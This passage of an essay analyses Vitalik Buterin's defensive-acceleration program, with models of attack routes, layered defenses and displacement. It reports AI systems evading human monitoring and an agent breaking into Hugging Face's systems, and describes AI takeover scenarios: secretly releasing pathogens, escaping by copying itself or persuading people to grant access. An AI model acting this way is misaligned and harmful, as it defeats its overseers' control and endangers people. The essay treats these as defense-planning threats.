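Progress since then has strengthened the objection. In July 2025 Buterin himself cited a trend of AI doubling the length of the tasks it could do alone about every seven months. This year the British government estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every four months. These trends measure different things, but over 18 months, doubling every seven months means growth of about 6 times, while doubling every four means about 23 times.

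Buterin's first answer is a hardware pause that would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He prefers rules on hardware to rules based on training costs because those costs change too quickly. A 2024 California bill would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

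In the most developed version, every industrial AI chip would contain a lock that needs three digital signatures a week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer devices would have no lock. The same signatures would unlock every locked chip in the world, so the signers couldn't stop one country's machines and leave another's running. They also couldn't quietly exempt an army, which is Buterin's main worry.

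Suppose all manufacturers added the lock from January 2028, and the world's stock of AI computing power kept doubling every year. Chips without the lock would still supply half of that power after one year and a quarter after two. Their share wouldn't fall below 10% until the spring of 2031, so a pause couldn't achieve Buterin's 90% cut before then. A 99% cut wouldn't be possible until 2034. By the critics' timetable, the pause would become usable in about the year it was needed. No treaty requires the lock, and governments would have to agree on one before manufacturers redesigned anything.

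A pause would also wear off. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a fifth each year, developers would make up for a 90% cut in computing power in about 17 months and a 99% cut in just under three years. They would probably find those methods more slowly with fewer chips for experiments, so Buterin's estimate of one or two years seems fair. He argues that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency, but that depends on whether governments would use the year to install filters, respirators and new encryption.

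### The same AI for defenders

Buterin's other answer is that the AI behind the danger would also speed up the defense. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies this to a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, the leading AI secretly spreads a dozen engineered diseases in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost magical powers while everyone else's defenses stay as they are. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

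He roughly estimates that better air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a stronger immune response could cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, just enough to bring a disease with an R of 18 down to 1. If better air only halved R, as he had suggested a year earlier, the combined cut would be ninefold and R would end at 2. His reply leaves out swarms of insect-sized killer drones and mirror life, a hypothetical kind of bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. He doesn't promise complete protection, but a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

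The argument holds only if local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, that AI can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and it hasn't talked people out of defending themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly rival AI could prepare for any particular attack, but doubted that such an AI would exist in time. He feared that if the defenders' AI were six months behind, the stronger one would think of something they hadn't. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the lead, but at least one of them would still need an AI that was really on our side, and building one might take longer than three months. Buterin's loyal personal assistants also depend on the unsolved problem of making an AI loyal. Abram Demski added in the discussion that if the best AIs were cooperating against people,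 those same AIs would be supplying the defensive technology and could supply poor versions of it.

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, defended Buterin in that discussion. He argued that a six-month delay matters less than Kokotajlo thinks, because installing infrastructure takes years and a takeover would too. He also suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat any good idea the AI missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that companies already neglect good ideas for ordinary reasons, so an omission would convince few people that an AI was hostile.

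Events this year have tested parts of the argument. AI helped defenders find flaws faster, and some defenders got the strongest models first. But it barely sped up the steps that depend on maintainers and machine owners, and people still have to install lamps in ceilings. The evidence on the gap between rivals is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in current cryptography within months of each other, but some estimates put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, longer than the six months that worried Kokotajlo.

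The weakest point is the loyalty of the AI defenders. During a test in July, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported the offer to defenders in the context of that incident, and noted that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, could sometimes evade human monitoring. A water company that installs such an agent gains a skilled defender that might itself become an intruder. Buterin's reply works against a leading AI if its rivals are trustworthy, close behind it and already installed. In 2026, only the second condition is met, and only partly.

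### Sorting the technologies

A program to speed up defensive technology has to identify which technologies are defensive. Jason Matheny of RAND suggests that before building anything, developers estimate how long it would take a rival state to turn it into a weapon, and how long it would take a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the early 2000s. Moulange recommends that everyone who works in biotechnology ask these questions. They are useful because the answers are numerical estimates that other people can dispute.

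It is hard to tell whether a defense worked because, as Owocki points out, success means that something did not happen. The value of outbreak monitoring, for example, may be visible only in a pandemic, which may never come. Funders who want results within a year will undervalue such defenses. Encryption protects criminals as well as dissidents, and Owocki warns against assuming that every privacy tool does more good than harm.

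The d/acc label also attracts people who want the money or the reputation. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, about 10% of the response is new behavior and 90% is people finding new ways to describe what they were already doing. He has also noticed projects that call themselves d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE." Funders could ask each applicant what it would have done without the grant, and pay part of the money only after independent users confirm that the defense helped them.

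Deciding which technologies are defensive matters less for coverage than this debate suggests. Nobody seriously disputes that filters, respirators, wheat and repaired software are defensive, and those make up the whole $81 billion. The hard cases are mostly AI models, protein-design tools and missile shields. Misclassifying them could be serious, but governments can start installing the uncontroversial equipment without settling those cases.

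### Discoveries that may have no defense

Even perfect sorting helps only with the threats on the list, and people who work on defense use different lists. Buterin's list has four domains. Owocki's has five categories, including protection for democratic rights and for collective decisions, but no separate one for missiles. Zaremba's includes the safety of AI models.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, raises a deeper problem. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would be a discovery that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. According to the hypothesis, the urn contains at least one black ball, and continued invention will eventually draw it unless the world becomes far better at policing and cooperation. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s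 had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, a case in which no shelter program would have saved the cities.

Defensive acceleration can lower this risk, but no one can know by how much. If each decade brought a 5% chance of a black ball, the chance over a century would be about 40%. Halving the risk per decade would lower that to about 22%. Better defenses might do this by making some black balls survivable, since stored food, clean air and scattered power supplies help against dangers nobody has imagined.

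For the rest, Bostrom considers extremely effective policing, including a "freedom tag," a device everyone would wear that would constantly send out audio and video for computers to interpret. Buterin sees this as dangerous in itself, since a powerful AI could take over the system and use it to attack. He prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves." Kokotajlo shares this preference but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible.

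Kokotajlo is right that the choice depends on the case, and mirror life is a good example. Natural immune systems might not recognize mirror bacteria, which could also infect animals and crops outdoors, where buildings can't protect them. In 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* urged that nobody create them. That seems achievable, because Sandberg finds that bans tend to hold when few people want a technology and making it takes years of expert work, as would be the case with mirror bacteria. A ban would be much harder to enforce on a black ball that was cheap and profitable.

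### Which conditions can be met

Congress could afford $81 billion over ten years, since that is less than half the Pentagon's estimate for Golden Dome. Sorting is good enough to begin. Adoption can be fast where one organization can act for millions of people, as with software updates and mailed respirators, but clean air in most buildings would probably take more than a decade, even if the law required it. Nobody can ever confirm that the list of dangers is complete.

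Whether there is time depends on how fast AI advances, and since a government can't wait to find out, the best response is to buy first whatever arrives soonest. Respirators could reach every household within a few years, and paying maintainers to repair open-source software could begin next month. Air filters should go first to hospitals, schools and public transport, where sick people or crowds share the air. A country that did all this by 2031 would still have most of its buildings unprotected, old machines that can't receive updates, no defense against a large missile attack and no agreed way to tell persuasion from manipulation.

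## What one undefended domain does to the others

Defenders won't finish all four domains at the same time, so for years at least one will lag behind the rest. Wei Dai thinks one lagging domain could be enough for a disaster. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, Dai argues that AI will probably be a much better scientist than people, so it will open many fields of technology at once. If attackers have the advantage in any one of them, that field alone might cause human extinction or destabilize the world.

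Buterin answered that one undefended domain "isn't a failure condition," because domains that favor defense can compensate. His example was the cannon, which ended the protection that castles gave. He thinks it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. He added that fixing cybersecurity would remove every scenario in which a superintelligent AI wins by hacking.

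A forum reader then asked how this compensation works, since strong cyber defense doesn't obviously make up for weak biological defense, or vice versa. The reader also found it odd to call the balance in warfare unclear when nuclear weapons exist. The cannon example is also weak because European engineers answered cannons mainly with better fortresses, whose low, thick, angled walls could withstand cannon fire. This new defense in the same domain shows that an attacker's advantage can be temporary, but not that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another.

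The 2025 forum post that rated the domains stated the worry as a "single domain theorem." If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over the world, defenses in the other domains can't stop them. This is true almost by definition, so its importance depends on whether winning any single domain would be enough. Robbing every bank would cause a depression but wouldn't give the thieves control of any army. The post suggests that an extremely deadly pathogen might be enough.

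The post also uses "domain" to mean an AI's abilities, such as hacking, manipulation and long-term planning, and most plans need several of these abilities. In one of the post's examples, an AI escapes from the computers it is trained on, persuades someone to copy it onto a machine connected to a weapon, fires the weapon and threatens to fire it again. Defenders can stop the plan by blocking any one of these steps.

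### Steps multiply, routes add up

An attack route is a sequence of steps, sometimes in several domains, that leads to a catastrophe if every step succeeds. A route's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones worked. If attackers try several routes, and success on one has no bearing on the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

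P = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

where R₁ to Rₙ are the chances of the separate routes.

In an example with invented numbers, an attack can take two routes. In the false-order route, an attacker breaks into a military network (a chance of 0.4) and then convinces officers that a forged order is real (0.5). In the plague route, an attacker obtains a dangerous pathogen (0.5) and the outbreak outruns the response (0.4). Each route has a 0.20 chance of success, so if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

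| What defenders harden | False-order route | Plague route | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Intrusion, tenfold | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.216 |
| Intrusion and forged orders, tenfold each | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.202 |
| Intrusion and access to pathogens, threefold each | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.129 |
| Intrusion and access to pathogens, tenfold each | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.040 |

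Cutting intrusion tenfold makes up for weak information defense, because officers who would believe a forged order rarely receive one. But it doesn't affect the plague route, so the total stays at 0.20 or above however good cyber defense becomes. Two threefold improvements on different routes do more than two tenfold improvements on the same route. Buterin is therefore right about domains that share a route, as Dai is about routes that don't share a step.

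Many attack routes share more steps than they seem to, so weak cyber defense can undermine a good biological defense. Suppose a DNA company's screening software catches 95% of dangerous orders, but an attacker has a 0.4 chance of breaking into the company's computers and switching it off. The chance that a dangerous order gets through is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43. If the company makes a break-in ten times less likely, that chance falls to about 0.09 with the same screening software.

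Weak information defense does similar damage. In the earlier example of a pathogen with an R of 9, respirators on 60% of people brought R down to 2.4. If a rumor halved the number of wearers, R would be 5.2. Other domains also depend on biodefense, since a severe epidemic would keep repair crews and network engineers at home, though this effect is hard to quantify.

Dai's argument gets stronger as the number of separate routes grows. If defenders have a 95% chance of holding each route, they hold all of them 81% of the time when there are four, but only 8% of the time when there are 50. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled this as a contest in which the defender has to hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender expects to gain nothing, even with an advantage on each one, and sometimes surrenders without a fight.

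The model assumes that losing one front means losing everything. AI may well open 50 new fields of technology, but few of them could cause a catastrophe on their own. Dai's argument depends on how many separate routes would each be enough to cause one. Nobody has a reliable list of these routes, and Buterin's has only three.

### Layers that fail together

Because any single defense may fail, the usual approach is to build several. Safety engineers picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so whatever gets through one hits the next. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, and they miss for unrelated reasons, only one in a thousand gets through.

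But the layers are often related. Suppose all three depend on the same power supply, or on the same AI model to raise the alarm, and this shared part fails 5% of the time. About 51 attacks in a thousand then get through instead of one, nearly all because the shared part failed. A fourth layer that depends on the same part would barely change that number.

An intelligent attacker causes a further problem because a person, unlike a pathogen, can test each layer beforehand and look for a path through all the holes. A skilled enough attacker may also get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. A family that installs five cheap security programs is no safer from a foreign intelligence service than a family that installs one, and would do better with a single device built to resist such an attacker.

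These limits are a reason to layer defenses that work by different principles. One clever change to a pathogen is unlikely to defeat air filters, vaccines and DNA screening together. Spreading defenses over several domains helps for the same reason, but only if the domains stay independent. A cyberattack might disable a germicidal lamp controlled by an online building-management system, but one with an ordinary switch would keep working.

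### Attackers who can choose

Most attackers would pick one route rather than try them all, as assumed so far, and they would usually know something about the defenses first. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied a game in which a defender divides limited resources among several sites and an attacker then decides where to strike. The defender's best plan is to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible.

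The weakest link is the domain where an attack is most likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has a 0.10 chance of success in biology and a 0.02 chance in each of the other three domains. A free attacker, who can work in any domain, chooses biology and has a 0.10 chance. A specialist can attack in only one domain. If specialists are spread evenly over the four, their average chance is 0.04.

| What defenders do | Free attacker | Average specialist | Half of attackers are free |
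|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Cut the other three domains tenfold | 0.10 | 0.0265 | 0.063 |
| Halve biology alone | 0.05 | 0.0275 | 0.039 |
| Cut biology alone tenfold | 0.02 | 0.0175 | 0.019 |
| Cut all four tenfold | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

Hardening every domain except biology tenfold doesn't reduce the danger from free attackers, but it reduces the danger from specialists by a third, a gain that Dai's argument leaves out. Halving an attack's chance of success in biology alone reduces the danger from specialists almost as much, and it also halves the danger from free attackers. Cutting that chance tenfold doesn't reduce the danger from free attackers tenfold, because they move to another domain once the chance in biology falls below 0.02.

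The last column uses a formula from Shan and Zhuang (2013), *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*. If a share q of attackers adapts to the defenses and the rest don't, the expected loss is q times the loss at the worst target plus (1 − q) times the average loss. They also used loss estimates for 47 American urban areas to study what happens when a government misjudges q. Assuming that attackers adapt was generally safer than assuming they don't, even when well over half of them didn't.

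The economist Jack Hirshleifer named this kind of problem in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which considered goods that many people supply together. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone supplies, as on an island where each family maintains one stretch of the sea wall. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone supplies.

Defenses on separate attack routes are weakest-link goods when attackers can choose the least defended route. Defenses along a single route are closer to best-shot goods, since one very good barrier is enough. Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. A family that neglects its stretch of a flood wall risks flooding its own house, but a hospital can hope that DNA suppliers will stop the next plague, and the suppliers can hope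 that hospitals will contain it.

That finding is only partly reassuring for d/acc. A family on the island suffers when its own stretch fails, but a careless DNA supplier loses almost nothing compared with the public. People are also less willing to maintain their own stretch if they expect a neighbor's to collapse.

### When a good defense makes things worse

Displacement occurs when attackers move from a hardened target to a softer one. In the examples above, it only cancels the benefit of hardening. When the softer target is more valuable to society, displacement can increase total harm.

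Suppose an extremist group chooses whichever attack is most likely to work. It has a 0.40 chance of sabotaging a water system, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 0.05 chance of starting an epidemic, which would kill 100,000. The group chooses sabotage, and the expected harm is 400 deaths. The government then hardens the water system, which cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 0.04. The group turns to the epidemic, and the expected harm rises to 5,000 deaths. If the government had stopped when the chance of sabotage was 0.06, the group would still have chosen sabotage, with an expected harm of 60 deaths.

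*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who divides resources between two targets without knowing exactly how much the attacker values each. The attacker sees the defenses before choosing a target. Either target can be protected so heavily that it becomes "too secure," because too many attacks shift to the other one. Bier adds that occasional small attacks can be a sign that a defensive strategy is working.

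Leaving water systems easy to sabotage is a poor remedy, because governments would have to know attackers' preferences far better than they do, and many attackers would strike the water system regardless. Some groups also give up when their preferred attack becomes too hard. It is better to protect the more dangerous target as well. In Bier's basic model, the chance that the attacker picks one target over the other depends only on the ratio of the two attacks' chances of success. If the government cuts both chances tenfold, the ratio stays at eight to one, the group keeps to sabotage and the expected harm falls to 40 deaths. This is a good argument for d/acc's insistence on hardening several domains together.

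Bier's results are less favorable to the "decentralized" part of the program. One defender who allocates resources across all the targets does better than separate owners who each protect their own, because separate owners ignore the attacks they divert to their neighbors. That applies to defenses that push attackers elsewhere, such as a guard at a door. Clean air and repaired software mostly protect the neighbors too, and separate owners buy too little of them. So d/acc doesn't need a central planner for filters, but someone should look at all four domains and ask where attackers will go next.

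### What happened after the metal detectors

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from American airports, which began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973. Hijackings then dropped. *Testing a rational choice model*, a statistical study of the timing of hijackings, also found that new attempts became less likely once metal detectors and checkpoint police raised the chance of getting caught.

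*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which each type of attack can affect the others over time. After the detectors arrived, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricaded hostage sieges increased. Stronger embassy walls reduced sieges in the long run and were followed by more assassinations. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that the victims of these assassinations were officials and military personnel outside the protected compounds.

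According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one. If that is right, airport metal detectors made flying safer without reducing the total number of incidents. They were probably still worth having, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than a hijacked airliner.

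This evidence has limits. Attacks changed in many ways between the 1970s and the 1980s, and a study of quarterly counts can't rule out every other cause. Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack rise and fall together, so a policy that reduces one can reduce the other. High-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures are rare.

When one place is protected, ordinary crime is less likely to move elsewhere than one might expect. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. They found signs that crime had moved in about a quarter of their comparisons, and about as often it also fell in places the project didn't cover. Most thieves are opportunists, and many go home if a car is locked.

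Covering every target seems to make a large difference. West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell sharply. Britain required much the same lock from 1971, but only on new cars, and thieves turned to the many older cars that still lacked one.

### Who can switch domains

Hostage-takers and hijackers need similar skills, so the switch that Enders and Sandler observed required little new learning. Moving from software to microbiology requires much more, and how much an undefended domain matters depends on how many attackers can make that move.

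Criminals who want money mostly stick to the kinds of attack that make it. A gang that extorts hospitals by locking their computers will go after schools if hospitals become too hard to attack, but it won't release a plague, because there is no money in it. Cyber defense against such gangs is therefore worth having even if biology stays undefended. The concern is that attacks will shift within the cyber domain, from well-defended companies to small ones that can't afford protection.

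Terrorist groups are freer in their choice of weapons, but still constrained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and spent years trying to make biological weapons. It failed, turned to nerve gas, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members were willing to use any weapon but lacked the skill to make biological ones. AI may supply that skill, as Amodei fears.

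Suppose one attacker in five is free today, and defenders have hardened every domain except biology tenfold. With the figures in the table above, the average chance of success is 0.041. If AI advice turned specialists into free attackers until four in five were free, the average would rise to 0.085. The risk would double even though no defenses had weakened, and nearly all of it would come from biology.

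States can already attack in every domain, so they are restrained less by lack of ability than by fear of retaliation, or of a disease they release spreading back across their own borders. Their choices also depend on how rivals interpret a new defense, which needs separate treatment.

An AI system that wanted power could be the attacker least confined to one domain. A model that knows both programming and biology can switch between them without retraining, and copies of it could try several routes at once. The formula for P would then apply, so even routes with small chances of success would add to the total. An AI that expects its makers to replace it within months might use whatever route is open at the time, so today's gaps could matter more than the state of defenses a decade from now. AI systems that work for defenders, unlike a hostile one, have to obey the law, but they can also count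 on money, staff and help from the authorities.

But a hostile AI, unlike a human attacker, has to run on computers. To escape its makers' control, it would probably need to break into other machines or copy itself to them, and it would need computing power for everything it did afterward. If nearly every AI attack requires a break-in early on, strong cyber defense also protects the other domains, as Buterin suggests. This protection fails if the AI can persuade people to give it access, if its makers have already given it a laboratory to run, or if a human attacker is using it as an adviser.

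### Where to spend first

Suppose a government has $40 billion, and every $10 billion it spends on a domain halves the chance of a successful attack there. The starting chances are again 0.10 in biology and 0.02 elsewhere.

| How the government spends $40 billion | Free attacker | Average specialist |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion on each domain | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Everything on biology | 0.020 | 0.017 |
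| Biology until it matches the others, then all four | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The best plan puts about $27 billion into biology and $4 billion into each of the other domains. It works better than an equal split whether or not attackers can switch domains. Even if they can't, starting with the worst domain makes sense because halving a chance of 0.10 removes more risk than halving a chance of 0.02.

When some domains cost more to defend than others, the best plan depends on which of the two kinds of attacker the defender faces. In this example, if halving the chance in biology costs more than five times as much as halving it elsewhere, the first dollars spent against specialists do more in the other domains. Against free attackers, biology still comes first, because they will attack there regardless of improvements elsewhere. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) reached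 a similar conclusion about defending many sites. The best policy against chance events is to spend money where it has the most effect, while against an opponent who chooses targets it is to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion.

The severity of attacks also matters. If a successful biological attack killed 100 times as many people as an attack in any other domain, the first dollar spent defending against specialist attackers should go to biology unless defending biology cost more than 500 times as much.

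Politicians tend to prefer more nearly equal shares. American counterterrorism grants once guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the money, and Bier quotes a rural county official who said, "We're getting stuff we won't use." In the 2004 figures Shan and Zhuang used, New York City faced 52% of the expected property losses from terrorism in the 47 urban areas but received 7% of the grants. A program with four domains and a lobby for each could easily make the same mistake of dividing money too evenly.

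In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) distinguishes spending that protects a single site from spending on border defense or intelligence, which can protect every site. He also considers combined deliberate and natural threats, such as bioterrorism and new diseases. Clean air helps against both. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin similarly argues that general biological defenses would work against several pandemics released together, or chemicals that become dangerous only in combination.

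*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks harder or less likely to succeed, from proactive ones, which aim to capture or kill attackers. Catching a group before it acts closes all its routes of attack and displaces nobody. Supporters of d/acc prefer defensive measures because policing on the scale that Bostrom describes could become a tool of oppression. Choosing defensive measures means accepting some displacement, which increases with every domain left unprotected.

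Cyber defense can reduce total risk more than biological defense when several attack routes depend on intrusion. Suppose there are four routes, each with a 0.10 chance of success, and attackers try them all. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.34. If three of the routes need an intrusion, making intrusion ten times less likely to succeed lowers that chance to 0.13, while a tenfold cut in the plague route lowers it only to 0.28. Neither cut alone helps against an attacker who tries only the best route, because a route with a 0.10 chance of success remains.

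Sometimes money can't improve the worst domain. No amount would stop a full Russian missile attack, so a defender who always spent on the worst domain first would put everything into a shield that doesn't work. Deterrence has to protect against that attack, and the rule of funding the worst domain first then applies to the remaining domains.

Announcing the order of work can also help attackers. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) considers a defender who knows better than the attacker which site is weak. Spending more on that site reduces the damage there but may reveal the weakness. In Bier's model, the defender instead prefers to make its spending public, because visible defenses influence where attackers go. Secrecy would help little in biology, where everyone can see that buildings lack filters, but it matters more for particular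 software flaws or power stations.

Buterin accepts that the transition may be rocky even if defense wins in the end, since sudden jumps in technology undo the assumptions that kept people safe. Suppose one free attacker tries once a year for ten years, with a 0.10 chance of success each time. The probability that at least one attack succeeds is 65%. If defenders cut the yearly chance to 0.02 after five years, the probability falls to 47%, and if they do so after two, it falls to 31%. In the online discussion of Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, one participant doubted that governments would build such defenses beforehand, since even Covid did not lead to massive investment in them.

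## Whether a partly hardened world keeps a balance among rival powers

If a government hardens its country so much that its rivals can no longer hurt it, it may feel free to attack them, and they may act before it reaches that point. Buterin's political case for d/acc assumes the opposite, that easier defense lets many independent powers live side by side.

Buterin argued in 2023 that where defense is easy, small self-governing communities can survive next to stronger neighbors, and their governments can be less intrusive. A country with secure computers has less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers, and one with fast vaccines has less reason to go after people who spread a disease. In 2025 he called this an "inherent tie" between easy defense and free government. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all until a protector takes power.

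He also fears that this protector would stay dominant permanently. Past rulers depended on officials in distant provinces and on soldiers who could refuse orders. With AI, cameras and software could watch everyone, and robots could replace the soldiers. Buterin thinks a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, might then keep control of a country. The fact that no ruler has lasted forever yet is weak evidence against him, because distant officials and disobedient soldiers helped bring many rulers down.

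### Mountains, islands and castles

Buterin cites Switzerland, island states, and Zomia (the highlands of Southeast Asia) as places that are easy to defend. His example of a place that is hard to defend is the Eurasian steppe, which is flat and open to invaders. He thinks conditions are best when trade is easy and invasion is difficult.

Switzerland is a weaker example than it seems. Its mountains did not stop a French army from conquering it in 1798, and since 1815 its independence has also rested on other powers' promise to respect its neutrality. Comparisons across many countries are even less favorable to mountains. Berkessel (2025), in *Rugged terrain and rigid hierarchy*, combined elevation data with surveys of about 157,000 people in 78 countries. Support for military rule, and for a strong leader who bypasses democratic processes, was higher in more rugged countries, even after controlling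 for economic and demographic differences. A country's institutions may not match its people's opinions, but Jimenez Ayora and Ulubasoglu (2015), in *What Underlies Weak States*, link rugged terrain to weak rule of law, low tax revenue and civil violence. They argue that mountains make it harder for groups within a country to cooperate. People in a valley that is easy to defend against invaders can also resist their own country's courts, so easy defense may lead to the disorder that Buterin expects from easy attack.

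Islands support Buterin's case better. Veenendaal (2020), in *Islands of democracy*, finds that island jurisdictions nearly all have democratic institutions, whatever their location or wealth. Researchers disagree about the cause. It may be isolation, which would help his case, but it may also be colonial history or small size. *Modalities of Geography* (2022), a chapter in a book on the origins of democracy, finds only tenuous links worldwide between democracy and either mountains or islands. The book's main explanation for democracy is harbors. They make trade easy, as Buterin's formula requires, but they don't make invasion difficult, because they admit enemy fleets as well as merchants.

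The political scientist James C. Scott argued that highlanders in Zomia deliberately escaped the lowland states. Sadan (2010), reviewing Scott's book, found the theory over-generalized. Among the Kachin, a highland people of Burma, some groups violently overthrew their chiefs, but ranks based on kinship and ritual remained. The British colonial army recruited most eagerly from the groups in the highest mountains, so altitude had not cut them off from states. Scott does not apply the theory to the years after the Second World War, because by then states had extended their control into the hills. If so, the mountains were a defense only until governments found a way around them.

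Buterin himself raises castles as the most awkward case for his argument. They were very good at defense, but they helped lords rule the peasants around them, and he says he does not want defense like that of "lords and castles." Easy defense protects whoever controls it, so it supports free government only when ordinary people control it. They can control an air filter or a published vaccine recipe, but not a missile shield. North Korea's mountains, bunkers and nuclear weapons keep foreign armies out but do not make its people freer.

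Easy attack hasn't always led to a single ruler either. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none rules the others, since each can threaten to strike back. A defense that only some of them have could upset that balance.

### A wall that invites an attack

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, uses three imaginary countries to show how this can happen. It criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration," the belief that speeding up defensive technology is enough to make the world safe.

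To conquer half of its neighbor Nationplace, Countryland would have to spend $3 for every $1 that Nationplace needs to stop it. This offense-defense balance of 3:1 favors defense. But Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so if Nationplace invades, it spends $1 for every $6 that Countryland needs for its defense, a balance of 1:6. Since either country might attack first, the essay multiplies the two balances, using a measure from the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann. The resulting compound balance, 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, is below 1, so it favors offense.

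Rearranging the terms shows what the compound balance measures:

(C's attack ÷ N's defense) × (N's attack ÷ C's defense) = (C's attack ÷ C's defense) × (N's attack ÷ N's defense)

The right-hand side compares each country's cost of attacking with its cost of defending itself. The essay concludes that both countries prefer attack, but the result guarantees only that attacking costs less than defending for at least one of them, which is enough to start a war. Suppose Nationplace needs $2 billion to attack and $1 billion to defend itself, while Countryland needs $3 billion to attack and $12 billion to defend itself. The balances are still 3:1 and 1:6, but only Countryland saves money by attacking.

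Countryland then builds walls and fortifications that raise the balance against a Nationplace invasion from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3:1, and both countries have good reason not to attack. But the wall also runs along the border with a third country, Stateground, which has secretly stored a highly contagious pathogen. Stateground never used it because the disease would have spread back to its own people, whom it could not afford to protect. Now the wall would keep the disease inside Countryland. The essay supposes that the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50.

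The essay rates the whole region by the geometric mean of 3:1 and 1:50, √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4. By this measure the region favors offense despite the wall. The essay leaves open whether averaging is the right method, and the table shows why it probably isn't.

| Compound balances in the region | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of countries at 3:1, one at 1:50 | 1:4 | 1:50 |
| One pair at 100:1, one at 1:50 | 1.4:1 | 1:50 |
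| Nine pairs at 3:1, one at 1:50 | 1.8:1 | 1:50 |

In the last two rows the average favors defense, although Stateground still has as much reason as before to release its pathogen. For attacks that could cause a catastrophe on their own, the worst balance is a better guide than the average, but it ignores intentions. Belgium could do little to stop a French invasion, but nobody expects one. A better measure is the worst balance between countries that have some reason to attack each other.

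The story is artificial, since few walls would contain a contagious disease, and the essay grants that the danger may disappear if people still cross the border. A vaccine is a more realistic example. A government that quietly vaccinated its own people against a pathogen could release that pathogen with much less to fear. If it published the vaccine recipe, its rivals could protect themselves too, and it would gain little from an attack.

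### Why two rivals agreed to stay exposed

Missile shields are the best-known case in which governments decided that a defense could make war more likely. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, American defense secretary Robert McNamara argued at a 1967 summit that a shield could start an arms race and provoke a first strike against the country building it. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected this reasoning, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on it.

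Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90% of the other's. One builds a shield that can stop 100 warheads. The table shows how many warheads would land on the country with the shield.

| | No shield | Shield | Shield, after the rival doubles its arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival fires first | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Rival fires back after a surprise attack | 100 | 0 | 100 |

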